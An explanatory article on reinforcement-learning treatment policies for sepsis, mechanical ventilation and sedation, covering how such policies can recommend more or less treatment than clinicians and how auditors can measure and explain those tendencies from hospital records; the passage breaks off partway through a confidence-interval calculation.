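# Limiting how aggressively reinforcement-learning treatment policies act, and helping clinicians understand their tendencies

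## How treatment policies are learned from hospital records, and what makes one aggressive

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning for sequences of decisions, where the result of an early choice may show only much later. A program receives a reward for good results and a negative reward for bad ones, and uses them to learn a rule for choosing what to do next. In medicine, that rule is called a treatment policy, and it maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment, such as a drug dose or a ventilator setting. Researchers have built policies for sepsis, ventilation, sedation, anaesthesia and blood-sugar control, among other things. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls acute care the most visible branch of the field.

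These policies often recommend systematically more or less treatment than clinicians give. The difference may be an improvement, or it may come from a quirk of the records or the setup of the learning problem, and a high estimated benefit does not show which. Nearly all the evidence comes from old records rather than from treating patients with these policies. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, describe the clinical effect of such systems as uncertain because most studies develop a model but do not test it prospectively.

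### One patient, up to eighteen decisions

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. In an imaginary case, a 50-year-old woman weighing 70 kg arrives in intensive care with pneumonia and sepsis. At eight in the morning, her mean arterial pressure is 58 mm Hg, below the initial target of 65 recommended in the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026). Her doctors have two main ways to raise her pressure. Intravenous fluid fills the circulation, but too much burdens the lungs and other organs. A vasopressor, usually norepinephrine, narrows the blood vessels but also carries risks.

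Her state is everything the computer has about her at that moment: pulse, pressures, laboratory results, age, the treatment she has had so far. The action is her treatment for the next four hours. In the usual set-up for sepsis an action pairs one of five vasopressor levels with one of five fluid levels, which makes 25 possible actions. The lowest level is no drug at all, and the other four divide the doses that clinicians actually gave into quarters. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, has these levels:

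| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) | Fluid (mL over four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

At noon, new measurements give a new state, and another treatment decision follows. The records usually cover 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, so there are at most 18 decisions per patient.

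The sequence ends with a reward. In the AI Clinician, it is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient has died, with no intermediate rewards. Future rewards are multiplied by a discount factor, γ, for each four-hour step until they arrive. The AI Clinician sets γ to 0.99, so a late death counts almost as much as an early one: a reward of 100 counts as 95 now if it is five steps ahead and 84 if it is seventeen steps ahead.

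The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the model expects if the patient receives that action now and the policy chooses every later one:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is her state, a is the action, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the courses her illness might take. Because the only reward comes at the end, these Q-values roughly measure her chance of survival. If we ignore discounting, Q is 100 times the chance of survival minus 100 times the chance of death, so a Q-value of 60 corresponds to 80% survival and 62 to 81%.

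The policy recommends the action with the highest Q-value, however small the lead. If a high dose of norepinephrine scores 62 and a low dose scores 60, it always recommends the high dose, as though the difference were certain. The method also models her illness as a Markov decision process, which assumes that what happens next depends only on her present state and the action, not on how she reached that state.

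### Learning without experiments

A game-playing program can learn online by trying moves, observing the results and adjusting. Learning to set drug doses or ventilator pressures this way would mean experimenting on patients, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call ethically impermissible in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment policies are therefore learned through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of past records without experimenting on patients.

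If the doctors gave the patient a low dose of norepinephrine and 400 mL of fluid, her record shows how she fared after that, but not how she would have fared under any of the other 24 actions. The model has to estimate those outcomes from similar patients who did receive those treatments. An action's data support is how often similar patients received it. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that value estimates for rarely given treatments are extrapolations, and that a method that searches for the highest value tends to favor those treatments.

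Suppose that 80% of patients in some state survive whichever treatment they get. If 300 of them received the usual treatment, their observed survival will be close to 80%. If only six received an unusual one, there is about a one in four chance (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26) that all six survived, which would make that treatment look perfect. With 25 actions in each of hundreds of states, flukes like this will turn up somewhere, and choosing the action with the highest Q-value selects for them. Yu and colleagues warn that a ventilator policy could similarly recommend excessively high inspiratory pressures merely because they were associated with better 90-day survival in a narrow, biased set of records.

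### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the system that most later work on sepsis starts from. That work has consistently kept the same data and problem definition, according to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026). The system that Pei and colleagues published in November 2026 uses a large language model to propose treatments and a separate value model to pick among them, but it still chooses every four hours from 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid.

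The training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues found 17,083 eligible admissions with sepsis and used 80% of them for learning. They extracted 48 variables for each patient in four-hour steps, and a clustering algorithm grouped these snapshots into 750 states, each representing patients in similar condition. The model's estimates of how patients respond to treatment are based entirely on counts of how often patients who were in a given state and received a given action moved to each of the other states.

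Before searching for a policy, they removed from each state any action that clinicians had taken there fewer than five times. They then started with a random policy, computed its values, switched every state to the action with the highest value, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. They ran this procedure 500 times with different clusterings, kept the model whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions in a second American database, eRI.

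In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended two of these choices against early criticism. They rewarded 90-day survival rather than blood pressure because treatments that improve a short-term measurement can worsen survival later. They conceded that the four-hour step was "quite coarse", but described it as a compromise between the data available and how quickly patients change.

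The same reply reports that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. Komorowski and colleagues offered this as evidence of safety, and it does rule out a policy made up of treatments nobody gives. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its public code and found a recommendation with little support in the training records. It concerned a state that occurred 632 times in those records, with mostly normal measurements. Clinicians most often gave patients in that state no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Clinicians had chosen that combination only six times, which is still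 enough to pass a minimum of five cases. The replication also exposed other flaws, including a bias towards predicting discharge.

Overall, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients in the second database had received. Those patients were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. Where the vasopressor dose given differed from the recommended one, clinicians had given less in 75% of cases, with a median shortfall of 0.13 µg/kg/min. Clinicians had given more fluid than recommended about as often as less, so the recommended reductions must have been larger on average than the recommended increases. Mortality was lowest where the doses given matched the recommendations, but this is an association in old records, and critics soon disputed how much the evaluation could show.

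### What counts as aggressive

Aggressiveness is how intensive a policy's recommended treatment is compared with a stated reference, for one drug or setting at a time. A directional tendency is a systematic departure from that reference in a given group of patients, towards more or less treatment, or earlier or later treatment. The AI Clinician is aggressive with vasopressors and restrained with fluids compared with recorded practice (the "behaviour policy" in technical papers). In a single score for both drugs, these tendencies could cancel out.

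Intensity is also separate from rarity, since the records can contain many examples of a high dose and almost none of a low one. Ji and colleagues call a recommendation "surprisingly aggressive" only when it is both more intensive than clinicians' practice and rarely observed in the patient's state.

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) trained a policy called VentAI on MIMIC-III to choose three mechanical ventilation settings. Tidal volume is the volume of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath so that they do not collapse. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the air it delivers. Each setting had seven levels, giving 343 combinations. VentAI chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg about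 three times as often as clinicians had, and PEEP of 7 to 9 cm H₂O 50% more often. It also changed the settings more frequently than clinicians did, a form of intensity that cannot be measured by comparing doses.

VentAI's tendency on oxygen is harder to classify, because the policy is restrained for a patient who would have been on 60% oxygen but aggressive for one who would have been on 35%. Peine and colleagues stress that it avoided FiO2 above 55%, and across 36,225 decisions it did choose such levels 1,353 fewer times than clinicians. But it also chose levels between 30% and 45% less often, by 2,191 decisions, and used 45% to 55% in place of both the higher and the lower levels.

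How aggressive a policy appears depends on the clinicians it is compared with. The MIMIC-III patients received an average tidal volume of 8.3 mL/kg. Peine and colleagues point out that lung-protective ventilation has since spread, so clinicians in newer records would probably be closer to VentAI, and the policy would look less restrained even if its recommendations stayed the same.

The same policy can act earlier than clinicians in one set of records and later in another. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already on norepinephrine. Across 10,217 patients from three outside databases, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock. Clinicians started it in 31%, at a median of 5 hours. The rule's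 median was earlier than the clinicians' in two of the databases, by 3 hours in one and 2 in the other. In the third, MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single Boston hospital, the rule's median was later, at 5 hours compared with 4. The medians also cover different groups of patients, since the rule would have treated many whom clinicians never gave vasopressin.

A guideline can serve as the reference instead. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. For the imaginary 70 kg patient, that is 2,100 mL. If her doctors gave 1,000 mL and a policy recommended 1,500 mL over the same three hours, the policy would be 500 mL above practice and 600 mL below the guideline. For patients whose circulation is still poor after that first volume, the Campaign accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach, so the guideline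 then gives a range rather than a single figure to measure against.

A policy that gives less treatment is not necessarily safer. The Campaign warns that both under- and over-resuscitation can cause harm. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* explains that, on a ventilator, too little PEEP lets the lung collapse and too much can reduce the heart's output, while too little oxygen starves the organs and too much is toxic to them. VentAI's lowest tidal volumes were lower than the evidence supports. It chose 2.5 to 5 mL/kg in 2,406 more decisions than clinicians did, an increase of about 5,100%, which implies that clinicians used that range only about 47 times. The Campaign recommends 6 mL/kg for septic patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. For those with respiratory failure but without the syndrome, it suggests 6 to 8 mL/kg over anything lower.

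A randomised trial has now tested the kind of treatment the AI Clinician tends to recommend, though the trial involved no computer policy. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock either to restricted fluid with early vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received a median of 1,108 mL less fluid over the first 24 hours. Both groups spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital by day 90. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group. Survival at 90 days, the outcome the AI Clinician was built to maximise, was also similar, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*.

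Favoring vasopressors is therefore not a fault in itself, but favoring them for every patient did not produce the survival gain expected from the retrospective estimates. A policy that varied the balance from patient to patient could do better or worse than either arm of the trial, and we cannot determine which from the trial's results.

### Hypotheses, advice and control

How much harm a policy's mistaken tendency can do depends on how directly its recommendations reach the patient. Zhao distinguishes policies that generate hypotheses, support a clinician, or control a device, and argues that the evidence required should increase as actions become more immediate and harder to reverse.

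The vasopressin rule is best read as a hypothesis. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. But researchers can test its idea of giving vasopressin earlier and more often in a randomised trial, with no computer at the bedside. By contrast, when a policy controls a pump or a ventilator, any harmful tendency affects the patient at every step, with nobody checking its decisions first. Yu and colleagues are working towards automated ventilation, and have so far tested their policy on past records and 98 simulated patients.

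The AI Clinician and VentAI were designed to advise doctors. The software would read the patient's record and suggest a treatment, and a doctor would decide. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in their 2019 reply that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. When software only advises, the treatment a patient gets depends on both the recommendation and the clinician, who may accept, alter, delay or ignore it, as Zhao notes. Clinicians' judgement protects patients only to the extent that they can recognise a recommendation that is biased in the wrong direction. A doctor who sees one suggestion to raise the norepinephrine dose cannot tell from it whether it reflects something particular to this patient or whether the policy suggests the same for nearly everyone.

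## Measuring how a policy departs from usual care

An auditor checks whether a policy recommends more norepinephrine for nearly every patient by running it on the records of patients it was not trained on. At each time step, the policy recommends doses based on the patient's recorded state, and the auditor compares them with reference doses. The results form a table with one row for each patient and time step, showing the patient's condition and the reference and recommended doses of each drug. The rest of the audit summarises this table in a way that preserves whether the recommended doses are higher or lower than the reference doses.

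### Choosing the reference

The simplest reference is the dose the patient received. It needs no modelling, but it reflects one doctor's habits, and sometimes a delay or a charting error, as well as the patient's needs. A guideline is more consistent where it gives a specific amount, as the Surviving Sepsis Campaign does for fluid in the first three hours, but it gives none for most of a stay in intensive care.

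A third option is a model of the typical clinician. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained a neural network to predict which treatment clinicians would choose for a septic patient in a given state. Such a model smooths out differences between individual doctors, but it has few examples to learn from in rare states, and its average can be misleading. If half the doctors give no norepinephrine and half give 0.20 µg/kg/min, the average is 0.10, which none of them chose.

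The auditor also has to choose which dose to subtract from the other. In this reference, signed deviation is the recommended dose minus the dose given, so a positive number means the policy recommends more than was given. Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the opposite order in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, where they built a policy for fluids and vasopressors during surgery. Their "dose excess" is the dose given minus the dose recommended, so a policy that favors less treatment has a positive dose excess and a negative signed deviation.

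### Counting actions and high doses

The first summary is a count of how often clinicians and the policy choose each action. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) did this for several versions of the AI Clinician, which they rebuilt using 20,496 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. One version used all 48 patient variables, and another used only six cardiorespiratory ones: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure), blood oxygen saturation and whether the patient was on a ventilator.

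Clinicians gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor about 25% of the time. The 48-variable policy recommended neither 15% of the time, and the six-variable policy 12%. Both policies would therefore give fluid or a vasopressor to many patients who received neither from clinicians.

The second summary is the share of time steps in which the recommended dose is above a threshold. The auditor should state the threshold before looking at the results, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that makes a policy look moderate. Drudi and colleagues report how often vasopressor doses were at least 0.45 µg/kg/min, the top level in the AI Clinician's scheme. Clinicians gave such doses 4% of the time, the 48-variable policy recommended them equally often, and the six-variable policy recommended them 6% of the time. The 48-variable policy thus recommends treatment more often than clinicians give it, but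 does not recommend the highest doses more often. Auditors can count ventilator settings and abrupt dose changes in the same way, as some of the later work on penalties does.

Drudi and colleagues suggest that their policies may score better than clinicians because the policies use vasopressors more aggressively. Their off-policy evaluation gives little support to this idea, because it ranked giving no drugs above the full model. In the best of 250 runs, the 48-variable policy had an estimated value of 90.4, but a policy that never gave any drug reached 92.9.

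Counts like these also don't show which patients get the treatment. Clinicians and a policy could each use high doses 4% of the time but never for the same patient. Detecting this requires comparing their doses row by row.

### Signed deviation and the agreement score

For one drug, the signed deviation for patient i at time step t is

dᵢₜ = âᵢₜ − aᵢₜ

where âᵢₜ is the recommended dose and aᵢₜ is the dose given. The mean over N patients, where patient i has Tᵢ time steps, is

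D = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1/Tᵢ) Σₜ dᵢₜ]

This formula averages within each patient first, so every patient counts equally. Pooling all the rows would give more weight to patients with long stays. The auditor calculates D separately for each drug, in that drug's units.

Another useful measure is how often the policy recommends more, the same or less treatment than clinicians gave. In 255,748 fifteen-minute intervals from 15,835 operations, the policy that Adiyeke and colleagues built matched the clinicians' vasopressor dose 69% of the time, recommended more 10% of the time and recommended less 21% of the time. In 41% of intervals, its fluid recommendation was within 0.05 mL/kg of the dose given. It recommended more fluid in 27% and less in 32%. On average, it recommended less of both treatments. The counts and the average can differ in direction, because a few large reductions can outweigh many small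 increases.

The 69% match is less impressive than it sounds because the median vasopressor dose in those operations was zero. A policy that never recommended a vasopressor would have matched clinicians at least half the time.

An agreement score measures how close recommendations are to the doses given, regardless of direction. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, define it for each stay as

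Cᵢ = 1 − (1/(K·Tᵢ)) Σₖ Σₜ |aᵢₜₖ − âᵢₜₖ| / aₖ,ₘₐₓ

Here K is the number of drugs, k is one of them, and aₖ,ₘₐₓ is the highest recorded dose of that drug. The vertical bars denote absolute value. A score of 1 means that every recommended dose equals the dose given.

The other parts of the formula tend to make agreement look high. Suppose that a policy covers four drugs, and that the highest recorded dose of norepinephrine is 1.0 µg/kg/min. For every patient at every step, the policy recommends 0.10 µg/kg/min more norepinephrine than clinicians gave, and it matches them exactly on the other three drugs. Its agreement score is 1 − 0.10/4, or 97.5%, even though the excess is nearly as large as the AI Clinician's median disagreement with doctors who gave less vasopressor than it recommended.

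Recent papers still use measures that don't show whether a policy treats more or less aggressively than clinicians. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* presents absolute dose deviations clustered near zero as evidence that its policy stays close to practice. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reports vasopressor deviations of 0.496 and 0.572 for two sepsis policies, but the definition does not specify a direction. The second policy is further from clinicians and could be recommending either more than they gave or less. Both policies score about 98% on Wanjari's other safety measure, agreement on extreme actions, but it puts giving no treatment in the same category as giving very high doses of both drugs.

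### When the average hides the tendency

A signed mean can mislead too. Imagine 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, all receiving norepinephrine and all with the same number of time steps. The highest recorded dose is again 1.0 µg/kg/min, and norepinephrine is the only drug in the score. The table compares three policies:

| Policy | Mean deviation, severe | Mean deviation, mild | Mean deviation, all | Agreement score |
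|---|---|---|---|---|
| More for severe, less for mild | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| More for everyone | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| Less for everyone | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The agreement score does not distinguish these policies. The overall mean distinguishes the last two but makes the first appear to have no tendency. Only the breakdown by group shows that the first policy departs from practice by 0.10 in every patient.

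The overall mean also depends on the mix of patients. The first policy has a mean deviation of +0.06 in a hospital where 80% of patients are severely ill, and −0.05 in one where 25% are. It would look aggressive in one hospital and restrained in the other, even though its recommendations for any given patient are the same in both.

An auditor should therefore repeat every summary by severity, by comorbidity (the other illnesses a patient has) and by time in the stay. It is better to group patients by their condition before treatment than by the dose they received. Suppose doctors give a dose of 0.10 to half of a group of identical patients and 0.30 to the other half, while the policy recommends 0.20 for all of them. If the auditor groups these patients by the dose they received, the policy will appear to overtreat the first half and undertreat the second, even though it treats them all alike.

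Doses also cannot go below zero, so where clinicians gave no drug, a deviation can only be zero or positive. This pushes up the mean in mildly ill groups. The action counts for each group help here because they show how many of its patients received no drug from clinicians.

### Severity: a policy trained on discharge summaries

The usual measure of severity is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as organs fail. *Smart Imitator* compares clinicians with learned sepsis policies at low, medium and high SOFA scores. Both used more vasopressor as severity rose, but the learned policies used more than clinicians did.

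Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, found a more mixed pattern. They had a language model read hospital discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5, then learned a reward from those scores. For comparison, they used the same learning algorithm to train other policies on more conventional rewards, such as survival alone. The data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays.

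Clinicians mostly chose low-intensity treatment, both for patients with SOFA scores below 8 and for those with scores of 8 or higher. The policy trained on discharge summaries favored minimal treatment for the lower-scoring group and moderate fluid with selective use of vasopressors for the higher-scoring group. It could therefore be recommending less treatment than clinicians gave in milder cases and more in severe ones, as in the first row of the table above. Signed deviations for each group would show whether it does.

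Instead, Tan and colleagues measured the distance between recommended and given treatment, combining fluids and vasopressors:

distance = √[(difference in fluid)² + (difference in vasopressor)²]

Because the differences are squared, the distance doesn't show whether a policy gives more or less treatment than usual care. The researchers therefore averaged the distance over each patient's stay and tested whether it was associated with heavier treatment, adjusting for age, SOFA score, comorbidity and other measures of illness. For the policy trained on discharge summaries, each one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with 60.7 mL more fluid per four-hour step (95% confidence interval 52.7 to 68.8). For the policy trained on survival, the increase was 17.8 mL (9.4 to 26.1).

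Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that their policy treats less intensively. That is plausible, because if a policy recommends little fluid, the treatment of patients who received a lot will be far from what it recommends. But a policy that chose treatments at random also had a positive slope for fluid, of 14.5 mL, close to the survival policy's. For vasopressors, the random policy's slope was much smaller than those of the other two policies. As Tan and colleagues say, these are associations in past records. They do not show that following the policy would reduce treatment or help patients.

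### Comorbidity: two policies for sedation and pain relief

Romero-Hernández and Camara's January 2026 sedation study shows how much a high agreement score can hide. They used 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV and kept 20% of the stays for testing, with no patient in more than one subset. Every hour, their policies recommended doses of four drug groups: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. Opioids relieve pain, and the other three are mainly sedatives.

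They trained two policies with different rewards. The first was penalised only for pain. Each hour's penalty was the patient's reported pain as a fraction of the maximum score, divided by the number of hours in the stay. The second had the same pain penalty, plus a penalty for death during the stay or within 30 days of discharge. The penalty for death was ten times the total penalty for maximum pain throughout a stay.

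Both policies agreed closely with clinicians overall, partly because training penalised them for departing from the recorded doses. Romero-Hernández and Camara checked whether the patients whose treatment most resembled each policy's recommendations did better or worse. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

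| | Trained on pain alone | Trained on pain and mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between agreement and mortality | 0.119 | −0.316 |
| Opioid deviation as comorbidity rises | increases | decreases |
| Propofol deviation as comorbidity rises | decreases | increases |

Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality, and closer agreement with the policy that also accounted for deaths with lower mortality. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less reported pain, and this association was stronger for the policy that accounted for deaths.

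The signed deviations show that as patients' comorbidity scores rose, the pain-only policy shifted towards more opioid and less propofol relative to clinicians, while the policy trained on both outcomes shifted the opposite way. In one patient with a high comorbidity score of 21, the policy trained on both outcomes tended to recommend less opioid than either the clinicians or the pain-only policy. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of comorbidity in the patients' measurements and earlier treatment.

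These correlations show whether a policy's deviation from clinicians rises or falls across patients, but not whether the policy recommends more or less than clinicians do. Suppose a policy recommends 3 mg less opioid than clinicians for patients with few other illnesses, 2 mg less for those with some and 1 mg less for those with many. Its deviation rises with comorbidity, from −3 mg to −1 mg, yet it recommends less than clinicians in every group. An audit should report the mean deviation in each group alongside the correlation.

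The mortality results are associations and do not show that either policy would cause or prevent deaths. Romero-Hernández and Camara call them preliminary and modest in size, and warn of confounding by indication, which arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome. Comorbidity alone could produce much of the pattern. The policy trained on both outcomes moved further from clinicians' usual dosing as comorbidity rose, so the patients with the lowest agreement would tend to have the most other illnesses. More of these patients would die whichever sedative they received, and a rank correlation does not adjust for comorbidity.

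The difference in dosing is better supported than the difference in mortality, because it can be measured by comparing recommendations with recorded doses, without assuming anything about what the drugs did to patients. The study shows that two policies with high overall agreement can tend in opposite directions in the same group of patients.

### Time: the hours before death

Policies can also diverge from clinicians' decisions over the course of a stay. Nanayakkara and colleagues trained sepsis policies on MIMIC-III to choose one of nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor each hour. For patients who died, the policies consistently recommended vasopressors near the end, and more often as death approached. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last 10 hours. The policies recommended fluids for these patients about as often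 as clinicians gave them.

The vasopressor gap persisted when Nanayakkara and colleagues changed how they sampled the training data, switched to another learning algorithm, and required a set proportion of separately trained models to agree before recommending the drug. It also appeared in patients they had kept out of the training data.

They explain that the clinicians and the policies probably had different goals. Families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop life-prolonging treatment. The training data did not record those decisions, and the reward depended on changes in organ failure and on whether the patient survived. The policies therefore kept recommending treatment to prevent death, even for patients whose doctors may already have stopped trying to prevent it. In those hours, a large positive deviation may be weak evidence of how the policy would treat a patient who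 still wanted full treatment.

An auditor should report these patients separately or remove them, but they can be hard to find. Drudi and colleagues excluded patients who had received a vasopressor but had none in the last 24 hours of their records, and who died within 24 hours of the records' end. This rule would miss a patient whose vasopressor stopped ten hours before the records ended. If the hospital's data include decisions to limit treatment, those would be better evidence.

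Patients can be grouped by time to death only in hindsight. This is a good way to uncover an odd tendency, but a clinician deciding whether to trust a recommendation needs groups based on information available at the time, such as hours since admission, current blood pressure or current SOFA score.

### Resampling patients to measure uncertainty

Each mean deviation needs a margin of error that accounts for repeated measurements of the same patient. A thousand patients with 18 time steps each produce 18,000 rows, but treating those rows as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, because rows from the same patient tend to be similar. In the extreme case, where each patient's deviation is the same at all 18 steps, the interval is about four times too narrow (√18 ≈ 4.2).

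The remedy is to resample whole patients, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* sets out the steps for diagnostic tests, and they carry over directly:

1. From the N patients in the audit, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every time step belonging to each patient drawn.
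3. Recalculate the mean signed deviation for each drug and group.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* compares resampling patients with resampling individual sequences of blood tests, for a model that predicts complications from those tests. Resampling patients widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.47 in the study's own test data and 1.68 in MIMIC-IV. For one rare disease, the data contained 21 positive sequences from only four patients. The resulting interval for the model's accuracy ran from 0.43 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

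Small groups cause the same problem in a treatment audit. A mean deviation of +0.15 in patients with liver failure is weak evidence if it comes from only four people, even if they spent many hours in intensive care. An auditor who checks 20 groups should also expect about one to show a tendency by chance at the 95% level, so auditors should choose the main groups in advance and check any surprising result in a second set of records.

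### Patients the policy would have treated differently

Even with more data, all of these measurements are limited to comparing recommendations in states that clinicians' own treatment produced. If clinicians had followed the policy from the start, many patients would have reached different states, and the policy might have recommended something else.

The imaginary woman with pneumonia and sepsis shows how this distorts a total. At eight in the morning, the policy recommends 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and her doctors give 0.05. At noon and at four o'clock, her blood pressure is still low, and the policy again recommends 0.10 more than she gets. The audit records three deviations of +0.10. But if she had received the higher dose at eight, her pressure might have recovered by noon, and the policy might then have recommended less than her doctors actually gave. The total can also be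 too small if early treatment would have caused a complication that needed more treatment.

The problem is especially direct when a policy's inputs include past treatment. Adiyeke and colleagues' surgical policy takes account of how much fluid and vasopressor the patient has already received, and they suggest that this may be why it recommends less than clinicians gave on average. If so, its lower recommendations are partly a response to what the clinicians had already given, and it might have recommended more if it had been used from the first incision, with less fluid already given.

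Keeping the policy close to recorded practice can reduce this gap. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) adds a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for imitating clinicians, so following it should lead to states like those in the records. The audit is then more likely to reflect how the policy would behave in use.

The alternative is to let the policy treat simulated patients, so that each recommendation affects the next state. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on fixed data and then tests them this way. An auditor can calculate the same action counts and threshold shares from such a simulation, but the results are only as good as the simulation's predictions of how patients respond. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and used its own model of illness to predict how patients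 would progress under the policy. They found that these predictions were biased towards discharge.

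## Finding out why a policy favours more or less treatment

Signed deviations only measure a policy's tendency, but a flaw like that bias towards discharge can help to explain it. To find such causes, the auditor studies a few patients closely, forms a hypothesis, and tests it on all the records.

### Reading a simulated stay beside the real one

Ji and colleagues call their version of this work trajectory inspection. It has four steps:

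1. Find states where the recommended action is rare and more intensive than clinicians' usual practice.
2. Take a real patient who was in such a state and simulate what the model expects to follow. At each step, the computer draws an action from the policy and then draws the next state from the model's estimated probabilities, until the patient survives, dies or reaches the maximum length of stay.
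3. Have a clinician read the simulated stays beside the patient's real measurements, treatments and notes, looking for anything medically implausible.
4. Turn each oddity into a question that the full set of records can answer.

For the first step, they looked for states in which clinicians had followed the policy's recommendation at most 1% of the time. Fifteen states qualified. They chose the one with mostly normal measurements, where the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor.

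The patient they picked from that state was recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors had started fluid and a vasopressor about eight hours into her stay. Four hours later, radiology notes mentioned signs of fluid on the lungs. By hour 20, where the simulations began, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced these treatments. They later gave her diuretics to remove fluid, and she went home five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

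The five simulated stays were also implausible. Two ended within four hours. In most of the five, the patient left intensive care while still on a vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch her before discharge. Her real blood pressure had risen soon after she received a vasopressor, but the simulated pressure hardly moved. In one simulation, a dose of 0.675 µg/kg/min had no visible effect for about eight hours.

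Ji and colleagues also searched for patients who died although the model predicted they would survive, since these cases can reveal a policy that recommends too little treatment. One such patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour, and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. The policy recommended modest doses of fluid and vasopressor, and he survived in every simulation. Neither could have treated the tumour, which was not in the model's data.

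Two patients are too few to show that a policy is wrong in general, but their cases raised questions about sample sizes, early discharge and vasopressors that Ji and colleagues could test on the full data.

### Six survivors out of six

In the bypass patient's state, clinicians had chosen the recommended action for six patients, and all six survived. They had chosen the most common action 161 times, with 148 survivors and 13 deaths (92% survival), so the rare, aggressive treatment looked better.

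If the true survival rate were 92% with either treatment, all six patients given the aggressive treatment would survive about 61% of the time (0.92⁶) by luck alone. A single death among the six would have reduced that treatment's observed survival rate to 83%, below that of the common treatment.

A confidence interval shows how little six cases can establish. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the survival rate p at which six survivors out of six would occur only 2.5% of the time:

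p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.54

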